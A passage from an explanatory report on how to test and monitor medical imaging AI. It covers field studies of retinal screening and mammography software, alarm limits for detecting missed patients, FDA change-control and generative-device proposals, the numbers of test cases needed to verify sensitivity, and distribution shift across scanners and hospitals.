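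The system's laboratory accuracy applied only to the images it accepted, and Beede and colleagues did not show that it misread those. Suppose it catches 90% of diseased patients with usable photographs, 21% of patients have no usable photograph, and only half of that 21% reach the specialist. The 90% and the half are illustrative. If disease is equally common in both groups and the specialists miss nothing, the screening service finds about 82% of diseased patients. Improving transport to the hospital could then help more patients than improving the network.

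A later study was more encouraging because the system remained largely accurate outside the laboratory. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who reviewed its work, and both had a specificity of about 95%. Still, nearly a third of the patients needed referral because of serious disease, unusable photographs or poor eyesight, and the benefit to them depended on whether they saw the specialist.

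### What a trial can settle

One objection to requiring this kind of evidence is that it takes too long to collect. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. In the meantime, a hospital without the software may miss cancers that it would have found.

A trial can report useful results before its last outcome is known. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes MASAI's interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The difference in detection was not quite statistically significant, but it was reasonable evidence that the software wasn't causing radiologists to find fewer cancers. A hospital could have used that result to start introducing the software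 cautiously, with monitoring, years before the interval cancer rates were known.

Rare harm is harder to measure because a trial needs so many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in lost sight from 2 to 4 in every 10,000 patients, a randomised trial for the retinal clinic would need roughly 118,000 patients in each group, or more than 23 years' worth of patients at the example hospital. Trialists usually measure an earlier and more common event instead, such as delayed treatment. This is sensible when the link between the delay and the harm is well established, but the claim then depends on an estimate, much as the targets derived from harm do.

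A trial also tests only one version of the software. MASAI used Transpara 1.7, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with the newer 2.1 on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Under MASAI's rules, the share of these cancers that only one radiologist read would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. But the two versions gave the top score to almost the same share of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%), which were the trial's main outcome.

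Repeating a trial of 100,000 women for every update would be unreasonable, but a developer can compare the new version with the old one on stored images, and run a smaller reader study if the update changes what radiologists see. For the change from 1.7 to 2.1, the comparison on stored images gives no reason to expect that more cancers would be missed. It can't show whether radiologists would become less careful because they trust the new version more, which is a reason to keep measuring after the update.

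### Keeping the claim under test after release

A hospital that keeps measuring performance can find out whether the claim still holds for its current patients, staff and software. The choice of measurements matters because some reveal a problem much sooner than others.

Problems with workflow and image quality show up quickly because measuring them doesn't require a final diagnosis. If the system normally rejects 3% of scans and starts rejecting 20%, staff can see within days that something is wrong. They can also track how often clinicians dismiss a flag and how long flagged patients wait for treatment.

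A drop in sensitivity is much harder to see. In the worked example, the hospital sees about 833 patients a month and the network flags about 157 of them. If its sensitivity fell from 98% to 96%, the network would miss twice as many patients, but the number it flags would fall by less than two a month. Chance alone commonly changes that number by ten or more, so the share of patients flagged could still look steady.

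The hospital therefore has to count the misses and set an alarm limit, the number of misses that triggers an investigation. At a sensitivity of 98%, it should expect five misses a quarter. With a limit of ten, the alarm will sound in about 3% of quarters, or roughly once in eight years, if nothing has changed. If the miss rate doubles, it will sound in about 54% of quarters. A limit of nine would catch the doubling in 67% of quarters but would raise the rate of false alarms to about 7%.

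These figures assume that the hospital learns of every miss immediately, but it may learn of one only when the patient returns with worse sight. Suppose 40% of misses come to light in the quarter when they happen, 30% one quarter later, 20% two quarters later and 10% three quarters later. The table shows what happens if the miss rate doubles at the start of the first quarter.

| Quarter after the change | Misses the hospital expects to discover | Chance that the alarm sounds that quarter |
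|---|---|---|
| First | 7.0 | 17% |
| Second | 8.5 | 35% |
| Third | 9.5 | 48% |
| Fourth | 10.0 | 54% |

After six months, there is a 54% chance that the alarm has not sounded, compared with 21% if the hospital learned of misses immediately. One additional person would be expected to lose their sight during those six months. Breast screening programmes face a longer delay because an interval cancer can appear two years after the mammogram.

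Audits can shorten the delay. A specialist could reread a random sample of unflagged scans, but at 98% sensitivity would have to read about 400 to find each missed urgent patient. It would be more efficient to reread mainly the scans that scored just below the cut-off, plus a smaller random sample to look for missed patients whose scans scored far below it.

American regulators have not settled who should do this work or how. In September 2025, the FDA published *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, a request for comment on which performance measures and data sources people use in practice, what should trigger a response, and how clinicians' use of a device affects its results. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices* describes some of the obstacles, including privacy law and the difficulty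 of moving patient data securely. The manufacturer usually knows the model best, but the hospital has the later diagnoses, so neither can calculate the miss rate alone.

### Changes agreed in advance

If monitoring reveals a problem, the manufacturer will probably want to change the network, and may be able to do so under a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, reissued in August 2025, the plan should contain the planned modifications, the protocol for testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If a change stays within the authorised plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer doesn't need a new marketing submission.

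For the retinal system, the plan might cover retraining the segmentation network for a new scanner. It would specify how many scans the developers need from that scanner and which patients the scans must come from, and it would require the updated system to still show a sensitivity of at least 98%. If the updated system didn't meet that requirement, the developers would have to keep the old version.

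This is a good way to preserve a claim about the network through an update, but to protect a claim about the clinic, the plan would also have to include measurements of what staff do. For example, an update that made the network's explanations more convincing might pass every sensitivity test and still make clinicians worse at noticing the network's mistakes.

### Devices that write reports

Generative models, which produce new text or images, are harder to test before release and to monitor afterwards. In 2026, the FDA gave its Breakthrough Device designation to at least two tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review (Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read), according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The designation is meant to speed up development and review, but it does not permit the companies to sell the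 devices.

A written report has no single sensitivity. It might correctly mention an enlarged heart, put a nodule in the wrong lung and omit a small collapse of the other lung. Testers can calculate a sensitivity for each finding they decide to look for, but they have to decide whether a nodule in the wrong place counts as found. Specificity is harder to calculate because a report could contain any number of false statements, which leaves no natural total to divide by. Comparing the wording with a radiologist's report doesn't reliably measure accuracy either, since deleting "no" from "no collapsed lung" changes only one word but reverses the diagnosis.

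Researchers have therefore started to count clinical errors. In *Evaluating progress in automatic chest X-ray radiology report generation* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists compared generated reports with the originals. They counted false findings, omissions, wrong locations, wrong severities and mistakes in comparisons with earlier images, and marked which errors were clinically significant.

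This takes a lot of expert time, so Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model to do the counting. Their score is:

> matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

A report with six matched findings and two significant errors scores 0.75 whether the errors are two missed collapsed lungs or two overstated patches of fluid. A safety claim would therefore need separate limits for the most dangerous omissions. The radiologist who signs the report may correct some errors in the system's draft and accept others, so the most relevant comparison is between the final reports that radiologists produce with and without the draft.

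The FDA raised many of these issues in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed change in policy. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to assess these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, because they may have too many possible inputs and outputs for testing on a representative sample to be practical.

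The first part of this "competency-based" assessment would be benchmarking, in which testers run the finished device on prepared cases. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten things these tests could cover, including whether the device recognises an emergency, indicates uncertainty, answers reworded questions consistently and works equally well for different patient groups. Testers would assess the whole product because the company's instructions and safeguards can considerably change how the language model behaves.

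The second part, clinical confirmation, would check the device under realistic conditions, using anything from stored patient data to a prospective study. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a working clinic but staff don't see its output. This would be a good test of whether the device works with real images and slow connections, like those in Thailand. Because staff don't see the output, shadow deployment can't measure whether they would rely on it too much.

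According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA also suggests that the device should have to match a panel of qualified clinicians or the median clinician in practice, and says that for some devices the comparison should involve the clinician and device working together. The law firm WSGR adds that the agency asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care patients would get without it, such as a delayed specialist review or no review. Developers of conventional networks face the same choices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not say how much evidence it would expect at each level of risk.

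The most consequential question is when safety must be shown. The FDA writes that it "is considering whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more reliance on monitoring. It mentions repeating the benchmarks periodically, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for declining performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy with a commercial interest because it helps companies bring such devices to market, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before release covers only one version and one group of patients, while monitoring continues and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The history of MASAI's software supports the first point. The second is also right, but monitoring finds a failure only after patients have been exposed to it.

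The retinal example shows how large that exposure could be. Suppose a regulator authorises the system because it flagged 98 of 100 urgent patients in the small test. Its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 93%. At that level, it would miss 35 urgent patients in its first six months at one hospital. On the earlier estimates, three or four of them would lose sight, while the hospital tolerates one. With the same alarm limit and delays as before, there is about a one in five chance that the alarm would still not have sounded.

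Fifty such hospitals would miss about 290 urgent patients in the first month instead of the expected 83, so pooling their data would make the excess clear even if only a tenth of the misses were discovered right away. A regulator could also limit the first release to a few hospitals where specialists reread every scan, and allow wider use only after those hospitals had seen enough urgent cases. The trade seems reasonable under those conditions, provided that someone has the authority and the data to stop the release. It is much harder to defend if the device goes to every hospital at once and each has to notice its own misses.

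The FDA's paper leaves these conditions open. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Covington says formal guidance could take months or years, noting that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance only years later.

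## How many test cases a performance claim needs

Someone has to show that the network meets the hospital's target, usually by testing it on a limited number of patients. In the small test from the earlier sections, the network flagged 98 of 100 urgent patients, which matches the 98% target. But a network with a true sensitivity of only 94% would do at least that well in about 6% of such tests.

### The lower bound has to clear the target

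Testers allow for luck by comparing the target with a lower confidence bound instead of the observed score. They calculate a one-sided 95% bound by a method that puts it above the true sensitivity in at most 5% of repeated tests. For counts of hits and misses, they can do this exactly. If the network misses *x* of *n* urgent patients, the upper bound on its miss rate is the value of *p* that satisfies:

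> the sum, for k from 0 to x, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

The left side is the chance of *x* or fewer misses when the true miss rate is *p*. The upper bound on the miss rate is therefore the highest rate that would produce a result this good 5% of the time. For two misses in 100 patients it is about 6.2%, so the lower bound on sensitivity is 93.8%. This lower bound is always below the measured sensitivity, so a score of exactly 98% can never verify a 98% target, however large the test.

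With no misses, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so after *n* cases without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the "rule of three". For an upper bound of 2%, the rule gives 150 urgent patients, and the exact number is 149, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is 0.049. If 10% of patients need urgent referral, testers need about 1,490 consecutive patients, or just under two months' worth at the example hospital.

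The FDA's draft guidance describes a slightly stricter convention, in which evaluators typically use a two-sided 95% interval. This leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so a network would need 183 urgent cases without a miss. The calculations below use the 5% level unless otherwise noted.

The choice of interval formula also matters. The Wald interval, which many textbooks teach first, is the score plus or minus about two standard errors. For 98 out of 100 it runs from 95.3% to 100.7%, which is impossible, and for 149 out of 149 it has no width. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested several methods by simulation in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. They fitted a smooth distribution to the outputs of each of 19 models on 12 classification tasks, treated it as the truth, drew thousands of artificial test sets from it, and counted how often each method's interval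 contained the true value. The Wald interval did poorly. The exact interval contained the true value more often than its stated 95%, so it is wider than necessary, but for a safety claim an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

André and colleagues also found that a classification study typically needs about 250 cases to produce an interval ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide often couldn't distinguish a sensitivity of 98% from one of 93%. The intervals that failed badly mostly came from datasets in which some classes were much rarer than others, as urgent patients are in most clinics.

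### The chance that a good network fails

A test with 149 cases and no misses allowed gives the hospital reasonable protection, but it rejects most of the networks the hospital would want. A network with a true sensitivity of 99%, half the permitted miss rate, passes only about 22% of the time. The probability that a network with a given true performance passes is called the test's power. To give the 99% network a fair chance of passing, testers have to allow some misses and enrol more patients to keep the same protection.

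| Misses allowed | Urgent cases | Consecutive patients at 10% urgent | Chance of passing at a true sensitivity of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 1,490 | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 2,360 | 32% |
| 5 | 523 | 5,230 | 58% |
| 12 | 969 | 9,690 | 82% |

In every row, a network with a true sensitivity of exactly 98% has at most a 5% chance of passing. The last row shows the smallest test that gives the better network at least an 80% chance of passing. That test needs almost all the patients the example hospital sees in a year, and the network has to score about 98.8% to pass. At the stricter level in the FDA's draft, the test would need 1,233 urgent cases, of which the network could miss at most 15.

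These numbers depend heavily on how far the network exceeds the target. A test of 386 urgent cases with at most three misses would be enough if the network's true sensitivity were 99.5%, but the test would need roughly 4,500 cases if it were 98.5%. A developer who can't find that many patients may do better to improve the network, or to choose a looser cut-off before the test and accept more false alarms.

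Extending a test after the network fails raises the chance of a false pass. Suppose the developer tests 149 cases and allows no misses. If the network fails, the developer extends the test to 236 cases and allows one miss, and if it fails again, to 313 cases and allows two. Each stage on its own has a false-pass rate of about 5%, but a network with a true sensitivity of exactly 98% has three chances to pass and does so about 9% of the time. Testers can use staged designs, but they have to set the stages in advance and make each one stricter than a single test of the same size.

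### Subgroups, repeated scans and rare disease

A network with an overall sensitivity of 98% can have a much lower sensitivity in some group of patients, so a hospital may want it to meet the target in each group. Testing three groups separately takes three times as many urgent cases, 2,907 instead of 969. Even then, a network with a true sensitivity of 99% in every group has only about a 55% chance of passing all three tests, because it has an 18% chance of failing each one. Raising the chance of passing all three back to 80% takes about 1,400 urgent cases per group, or 4,200 in total.

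This is impractical for small groups. In the earlier example, severely short-sighted patients made up 5% of urgent patients at the first clinic, or 0.5% of all patients if urgent cases are again 10% of the total. Finding 969 such urgent patients would take about 194,000 consecutive patients, which the example hospital would need more than 19 years to see.

The hospital could instead set a lower minimum for small groups. Testers can verify a sensitivity of at least 90% with 29 cases and no misses, which would take about 5,800 consecutive patients. The invented network missed 12% of the short-sighted group, and it would pass this test only 2.5% of the time. So a fairly small test can detect a serious weakness, although a network with a true sensitivity of 98% in that group would also fail it 44% of the time. (None of this helps with a group that nobody has recorded.)

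Testing more groups raises the chance of a false claim if the developer wants to claim good performance in whichever groups pass. With ten groups and a true sensitivity of exactly 98% in each, the chance that at least one passes by luck is up to 40%. In its draft, the FDA therefore asks manufacturers to say in advance how they will control the overall error rate when they test several claims.

Several scans from one patient can make a test look larger than it is, as with the 500 scans from 100 urgent patients in the earlier example. If each patient contributes *m* scans, a common approximation for the number of independent cases they are worth is:

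> effective number = number of scans ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the network's errors on two scans of the same patient. For those 500 scans, the effective number is 500 if the errors are unrelated, 167 if ρ is 0.5, and 100 if the network gets each patient's scans either all right or all wrong. The last case applies to the example, where every miss came from the same two patients. Testers who treated the scans as independent would calculate a lower bound of 96.6%, but the evidence supports only 93.8%.

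The FDA's draft warns that ignoring this correlation produces intervals that are too narrow. One solution it mentions is the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the test data and records how much the result varies. If patients have repeated scans, the computer has to draw whole patients with all their scans. But the bootstrap cannot replace the exact bound when the network has missed nobody, because every new sample will also show a sensitivity of 100%.

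When a disease is rare, a test needs many more patients to include enough positive cases. A clinic where 2% of patients need urgent referral would have to test about 48,000 consecutive patients to find 969 urgent cases. In breast screening, where radiologists find roughly six cancers per 1,000 women, finding 969 cancers would mean screening about 160,000 women, more than the 105,934 in the entire MASAI trial.

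### Enriched test sets

Testers can avoid most of this work by building an enriched test set from an archive. They select as many diseased cases as they need and add fewer disease-free cases than consecutive screening would include. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* tested two commercial breast cancer products on 1,000 screening mammograms, 400 of which showed cancer. At six cancers per 1,000 women, finding 400 cancers would have required about 67,000 consecutive women.

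Enriching the test set with diseased cases does not distort sensitivity or specificity if the diseased and disease-free cases are each a fair sample of such patients at the clinic. Sensitivity depends only on the diseased cases and specificity only on the disease-free ones, so the ratio of diseased to disease-free cases affects neither measure. The retinal test could use 969 urgent cases and perhaps 1,000 others, so experts would need to establish about 2,000 reference diagnoses instead of 9,690.

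Predictive values do depend on the ratio. The invented network's positive predictive value, 52% in the clinic where 10% of patients are urgent, would be 87% on a test set with 40% urgent cases. A brochure that quoted the higher figure would mislead staff about how often to believe a flag. Testers should instead calculate the value from the clinic's own share of urgent patients:

> positive predictive value = (sensitivity × share) ÷ (sensitivity × share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share))

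A worse problem arises if the archive's diseased cases are easier than the clinic's, perhaps because testers kept only cases with clear scans and undisputed diagnoses. At the first clinic, the invented network misses 1% of urgent patients with clear scans and 2% of urgent patients overall. If testers used only clear scans, the network's chance of passing the 969-case test would rise from 5% to 82%, even though it only just meets the target in the clinic. Selecting urgent cases at random from everyone the clinic has seen would prevent this.

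### Fixing the cut-off and protecting the test data

These calculations are valid only if the developer fixed the operating point before the test. Otherwise the developer can choose one that produces the required score. Suppose the developer runs a network on 100 urgent patients and then sets the cut-off at the third-lowest score, so that exactly two patients fall below it. The observed sensitivity is 98%, which any network could achieve this way. Among new patients of the same kind, this cut-off would miss three in 101 on average, or about 3%. There is a 68% chance that the true sensitivity at this cut-off is below 98%.

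Choosing among versions of a network has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on the same 149 urgent cases, and each has a true sensitivity of exactly 98%. If their errors were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one version missed none of the cases. Versions of one network tend to miss the same patients, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) identifies testing many models on identical data and reporting the best as a common source of inflated results.

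The safest solution is to use each test set once, but that is difficult when urgent cases are scarce. A developer who expects to need up to 20 attempts could divide the permitted 5% error equally among them. Each version would then need 297 cases without a miss, about twice as many as before. This works only if the developer learns only whether each version passed. A developer who sees which patients a version missed can tune the next version to those patients, which turns the test set into development data.

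### The size of published tests

Few published tests come close to the numbers above. Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. Among papers with a separate test set, the median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. If 10% of those 500 images showed disease, and each came from a different patient, a network that missed none of the 50 diseased cases would have a lower bound on sensitivity of 94.2%.

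More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, typically by about one percentage point, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. According to the review, a convincing claim of a one-point gain in classification accuracy needs a test set at least eight times the median size. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024), by the same team, had found even less reporting of uncertainty, with only one of 221 segmentation papers from that meeting giving a confidence interval. These papers compare methods, and most don't claim that anything is safe to use, but a hospital that relied on their scores would usually not know how precise the scores were.

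The public evidence on marketed products is also thin. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices authorised up to July 2023, about three quarters of them in radiology. Only 24% reported sensitivity. Fewer than half gave a sample size, and the median among those that did was 300. The abstract calls these samples training data, but the results list them among the details of each device's study, so the median is only a rough guide to test size. If a test had 300 patients, 30 of them diseased, detecting all 30 would support a claim of at least about 90% sensitivity.

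*FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) found prospective testing for only 33 of 717 radiology devices, or 5%. Both surveys relied mainly on the public summaries, and manufacturers may have given the FDA results that the summaries leave out. Even so, a hospital choosing between two products often can't find out how many diseased patients either product was tested on.

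### Whether earlier evidence can reduce the number

A developer usually has some evidence about the network before the final test, such as validation results or a good record at another hospital, and it seems wasteful to ignore it. Bayesian methods can include this evidence. The assessor expresses it as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible miss rates, and updates the prior with the test results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the standard calculation, which gives the probability that the failure rate is below a stated limit after *n* tests without a failure.

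With a uniform prior, which treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the assessor needs 148 urgent cases without a miss to be 95% sure that the miss rate is at most 2%, one fewer than without a prior. An assessor whose earlier evidence is equivalent to another 99 cases without a miss would need only 49 new ones.

A network with a true sensitivity below 98% has at most a 5% chance of passing the 149-case test, but this does not mean that a network that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the target. Suppose half the networks that developers submit have a true sensitivity of 99%, and the other half are just below 98%. About 22% of the first half and 5% of the second would pass, so only about 82% of the networks that pass would meet the target. A hospital probably cares more about that 82% than about the 5%, which is a good reason to take the Bayesian calculation seriously.

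Critics object that the answer depends on a prior the assessor can seldom fully justify. An assessor may have grounds for being 80% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%, but none for saying how the probability is spread above and below that figure. That spread can affect how many test cases are needed. Under one common smooth prior that fits the 80% statement, the assessor is already 96% confident that the miss rate is at most 2% and needs no test.

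Conservative Bayesian inference is a response to this problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the assessor specifies only the parts of the prior that the evidence supports, then takes the least favourable result from all the priors that fit. If the assessor has confidence θ that the miss rate is at most ε, the worst such prior puts probability θ on exactly ε and the rest just above the limit *b*. After *n* cases without a miss, the confidence that the miss rate is at most *b* is at least:

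> θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With ε at 1% and *b* at 2%, the number of urgent cases needed for 95% confidence varies greatly with θ.

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 1% | Urgent cases without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 291 |
| 80% | 154 |
| 90% | 74 |

An assessor who is 80% confident beforehand therefore needs slightly more cases than the ordinary test requires. The method reduces the number only when the prior evidence is strong. If the assessor has specified only θ and ε, a single miss reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because all of θ could have been on a miss rate of exactly zero, which the miss rules out. The assessor then has to specify more of the prior to get a useful answer. As they do, the conservative results approach the ordinary Bayesian ones, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference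 Problems* (2025).

Defenders of the method can argue that the result holds for every prior that fits the evidence, including the assessor's real one, so it doesn't matter that nobody believes in a prior with all its probability at two points. The standard calculation separately assumes i.i.d. testing, in which each case is independent and comes from the same population. Some of this research extends the conservative approach to tests that may be correlated.

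Justifying θ is harder. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work by members of their team showed how to combine prior knowledge with test results, but not where to get that knowledge. They propose getting it from their own reliability estimate. But in their first toy problem, the network's error rate on test points was nearly four times that estimate. A prior based on it would have been too optimistic and would have led to too few test cases.

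A developer's validation results are also weak grounds for a high θ, since the developer tuned the network on those cases. Results from an independent test of the same version are much stronger grounds. A hospital could reasonably count that test's cases towards its total if it also published the result without them, so that others could see how much the conclusion depended on the prior. But 100 urgent patients from another hospital provide as much evidence as 100 of its own only if the network performs equally well on both groups.

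## Whether test results carry over to other patients, scanners and hospitals

Every calculation in the previous section treated the test patients and the clinic's future patients as random draws from the same distribution. In symbols, P(X, Y), the joint distribution of the image X and the correct diagnosis Y, must be the same in the test as in use. A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients were sampled. If a hospital replaces its scanner after the test, the old interval may no longer apply, and testing more patients on the old scanner wouldn't have prevented this.

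Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, say that this assumption often fails when clinics start using a network. Researchers call the mismatch distribution shift.

### What can change

Castro and colleagues add a third variable, Z, for the patient's actual anatomy. The image is an imperfect measurement of Z, so a change in the patients differs from a change in the scanner. They distinguish five kinds of shift.

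| What changes | In symbols | Imaging example |
|---|---|---|
| Image acquisition | P(X given Z) | A weaker MRI scanner produces less detailed images of the same prostate |
| Patient mix | P(Z) | Older men have prostates of a different size and shape |
| Disease prevalence | P(Y) | One hospital's chest X-rays show pneumonia far more often than another's |
| Diagnostic practice | P(Y given X) | Two hospitals grade the same image differently |
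| Appearance of the disease | P(Z given Y) | Patients arrive earlier, when the disease has changed the anatomy less |

Each kind of change needs a different remedy. If only the patient mix changes, a well-fitted network should still work, provided its training data included patients like the new ones. Developers can often reduce scanner differences by standardising the images. Castro and colleagues see no general way to correct for a change in diagnostic practice or in how the disease appears, unless someone knows a good deal about the change.

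Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can make a network perform worse. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that adjusting a network for a new prevalence may drastically degrade its clinical performance when it is the images that have changed. Methods that compensate for a new scanner fail when the prevalence has changed.

Several things usually change at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) lists differences in technology, demographics, prevalence and season between skin images from American clinics and others from Australia and New Zealand. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that a single hospital can also change over time, for example when a new disease appears during a pandemic.

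The way researchers collect cases can also make a test set unrepresentative. Doctors usually biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a test set of biopsied lesions leaves out most of the harmless ones that a clinic sees, even if every lesion in the set came from that clinic.

### Fewer urgent patients, and milder disease

The effect of a change in prevalence is the easiest to calculate. In the earlier example, when the share of urgent patients fell from 10% to 2%, the invented network's positive predictive value fell from 52% to 17%, even though its sensitivity stayed at 98% and its specificity at 90%.

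The change also affects whether the network meets the hospital's two limits on harm. With 10,000 patients a year, it now raises 980 false alarms, more than the 900 the urgent clinic can handle. But it misses only four urgent patients a year, and on the earlier estimates 0.4 people a year lose their sight as a result, well below the limit of two. The stricter cut-off (90% sensitivity, 97% specificity) would meet both limits here, although it was far too dangerous at the first hospital. Each urgent patient would still be five times as likely to be missed as at the looser cut-off, so a hospital might reasonably refuse to use it.

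Prevalence also affects whether the probabilities a network reports are correct. Suppose the network gives a patient a 30% chance of needing urgent referral, and this is correct for patients like her at the first clinic. Her odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. The average patient's odds there are 0.11, so her scan multiplies the odds by about 3.9. At the second clinic the average patient's odds are 0.02, so the same scan would raise them to about 0.08, which is a probability of about 7%.

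*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) therefore says that developers need to recalibrate a network when prevalence changes, and that decision rules tuned at the old prevalence may not carry over. Recalibration can affect safety too. If the second clinic corrects the probabilities but still flags everyone above 10%, it will no longer flag this patient, and its sensitivity will fall.

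In real clinics, sensitivity often changes along with prevalence, even when the cut-off stays the same, because both depend on how patients got there. A specialist clinic sees many urgent cases, partly because others have already filtered its patients, and many of these patients have obvious disease. A screening service sees fewer urgent cases, and more of them are at an early stage.

Suppose the network misses 1% of urgent patients with advanced disease and 5% of those with early disease. If three quarters of a clinic's urgent patients have advanced disease, the network misses 2% overall and meets the 98% target. If three quarters have early disease, it misses 4% and fails the target. The miss rates for more and less severe disease differed more in the IDx-DR trial, where the system missed about 3% of patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease and 15% of the others with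 more than mild retinopathy. Specificity may rise as sensitivity falls, since a screening service also sees more people whose eyes are plainly healthy.

### The retinal system on a second scanner

In the Moorfields study, De Fauw and colleagues ran their system, without retraining it, on scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's scanner, the Spectralis. The scanner was the main change. The system made the wrong referral for 46.6% of these patients, compared with 5.5% on the original scanner. The segmentation network had mapped unfamiliar-looking structures as extra layers of the retina, and its five copies produced very different maps.

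The researchers then hand-labelled parts of 152 other Spectralis scans and retrained the segmentation network on these and the original scans. They didn't change the classification network. On the same 116 patients, the system now made four wrong referrals, or 3.4%. Five retina specialists, who also had photographs and clinical notes, each made between two and four.

This is strong evidence that the original errors came from the appearance of the images, because the classification network worked well without retraining once it received usable maps. The evidence for the retrained system's accuracy is weaker, since the 95% interval around its 3.4% error rate runs from about 0.9% to 8.6%. Even if all 116 patients had needed urgent referral, they would have been too few to verify a sensitivity of 98%. All of them came from Moorfields, so another hospital with the same scanner would still have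 to consider how its patients differ.

A smaller trial with a third make of scanner gave an error rate of 16.4% on 61 scans. Retraining with six hand-labelled scans reduced it to 9.8%. The error rate therefore tripled on one unfamiliar scanner and rose more than eightfold on another. Neither increase was apparent from the 997-patient test on the original machine.

### Networks that recognise the hospital

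A network can also rely on a shortcut, which is researchers' term for something that is merely correlated with the disease in the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on new patients from both places and from a hospital network in Indiana. They used 158,323 X-rays in all. The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test data.

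| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained only on NIH patients and the one trained only on Mount Sinai patients each did significantly worse at the other hospital. The network trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931 on a test set that mixed the two hospitals' patients, but on either hospital's patients alone it did about as well as the network trained only there.

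Pneumonia was labelled on 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only about 1% of those from the NIH, so anyone who could tell which hospital an X-ray came from could rank the mixed set fairly well without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. They also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

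To check that the difference in prevalence was responsible, the researchers built artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% overall had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network trained on these patients had an AUC of 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The imbalance therefore improved the internal test result while probably making the network less accurate at other hospitals.

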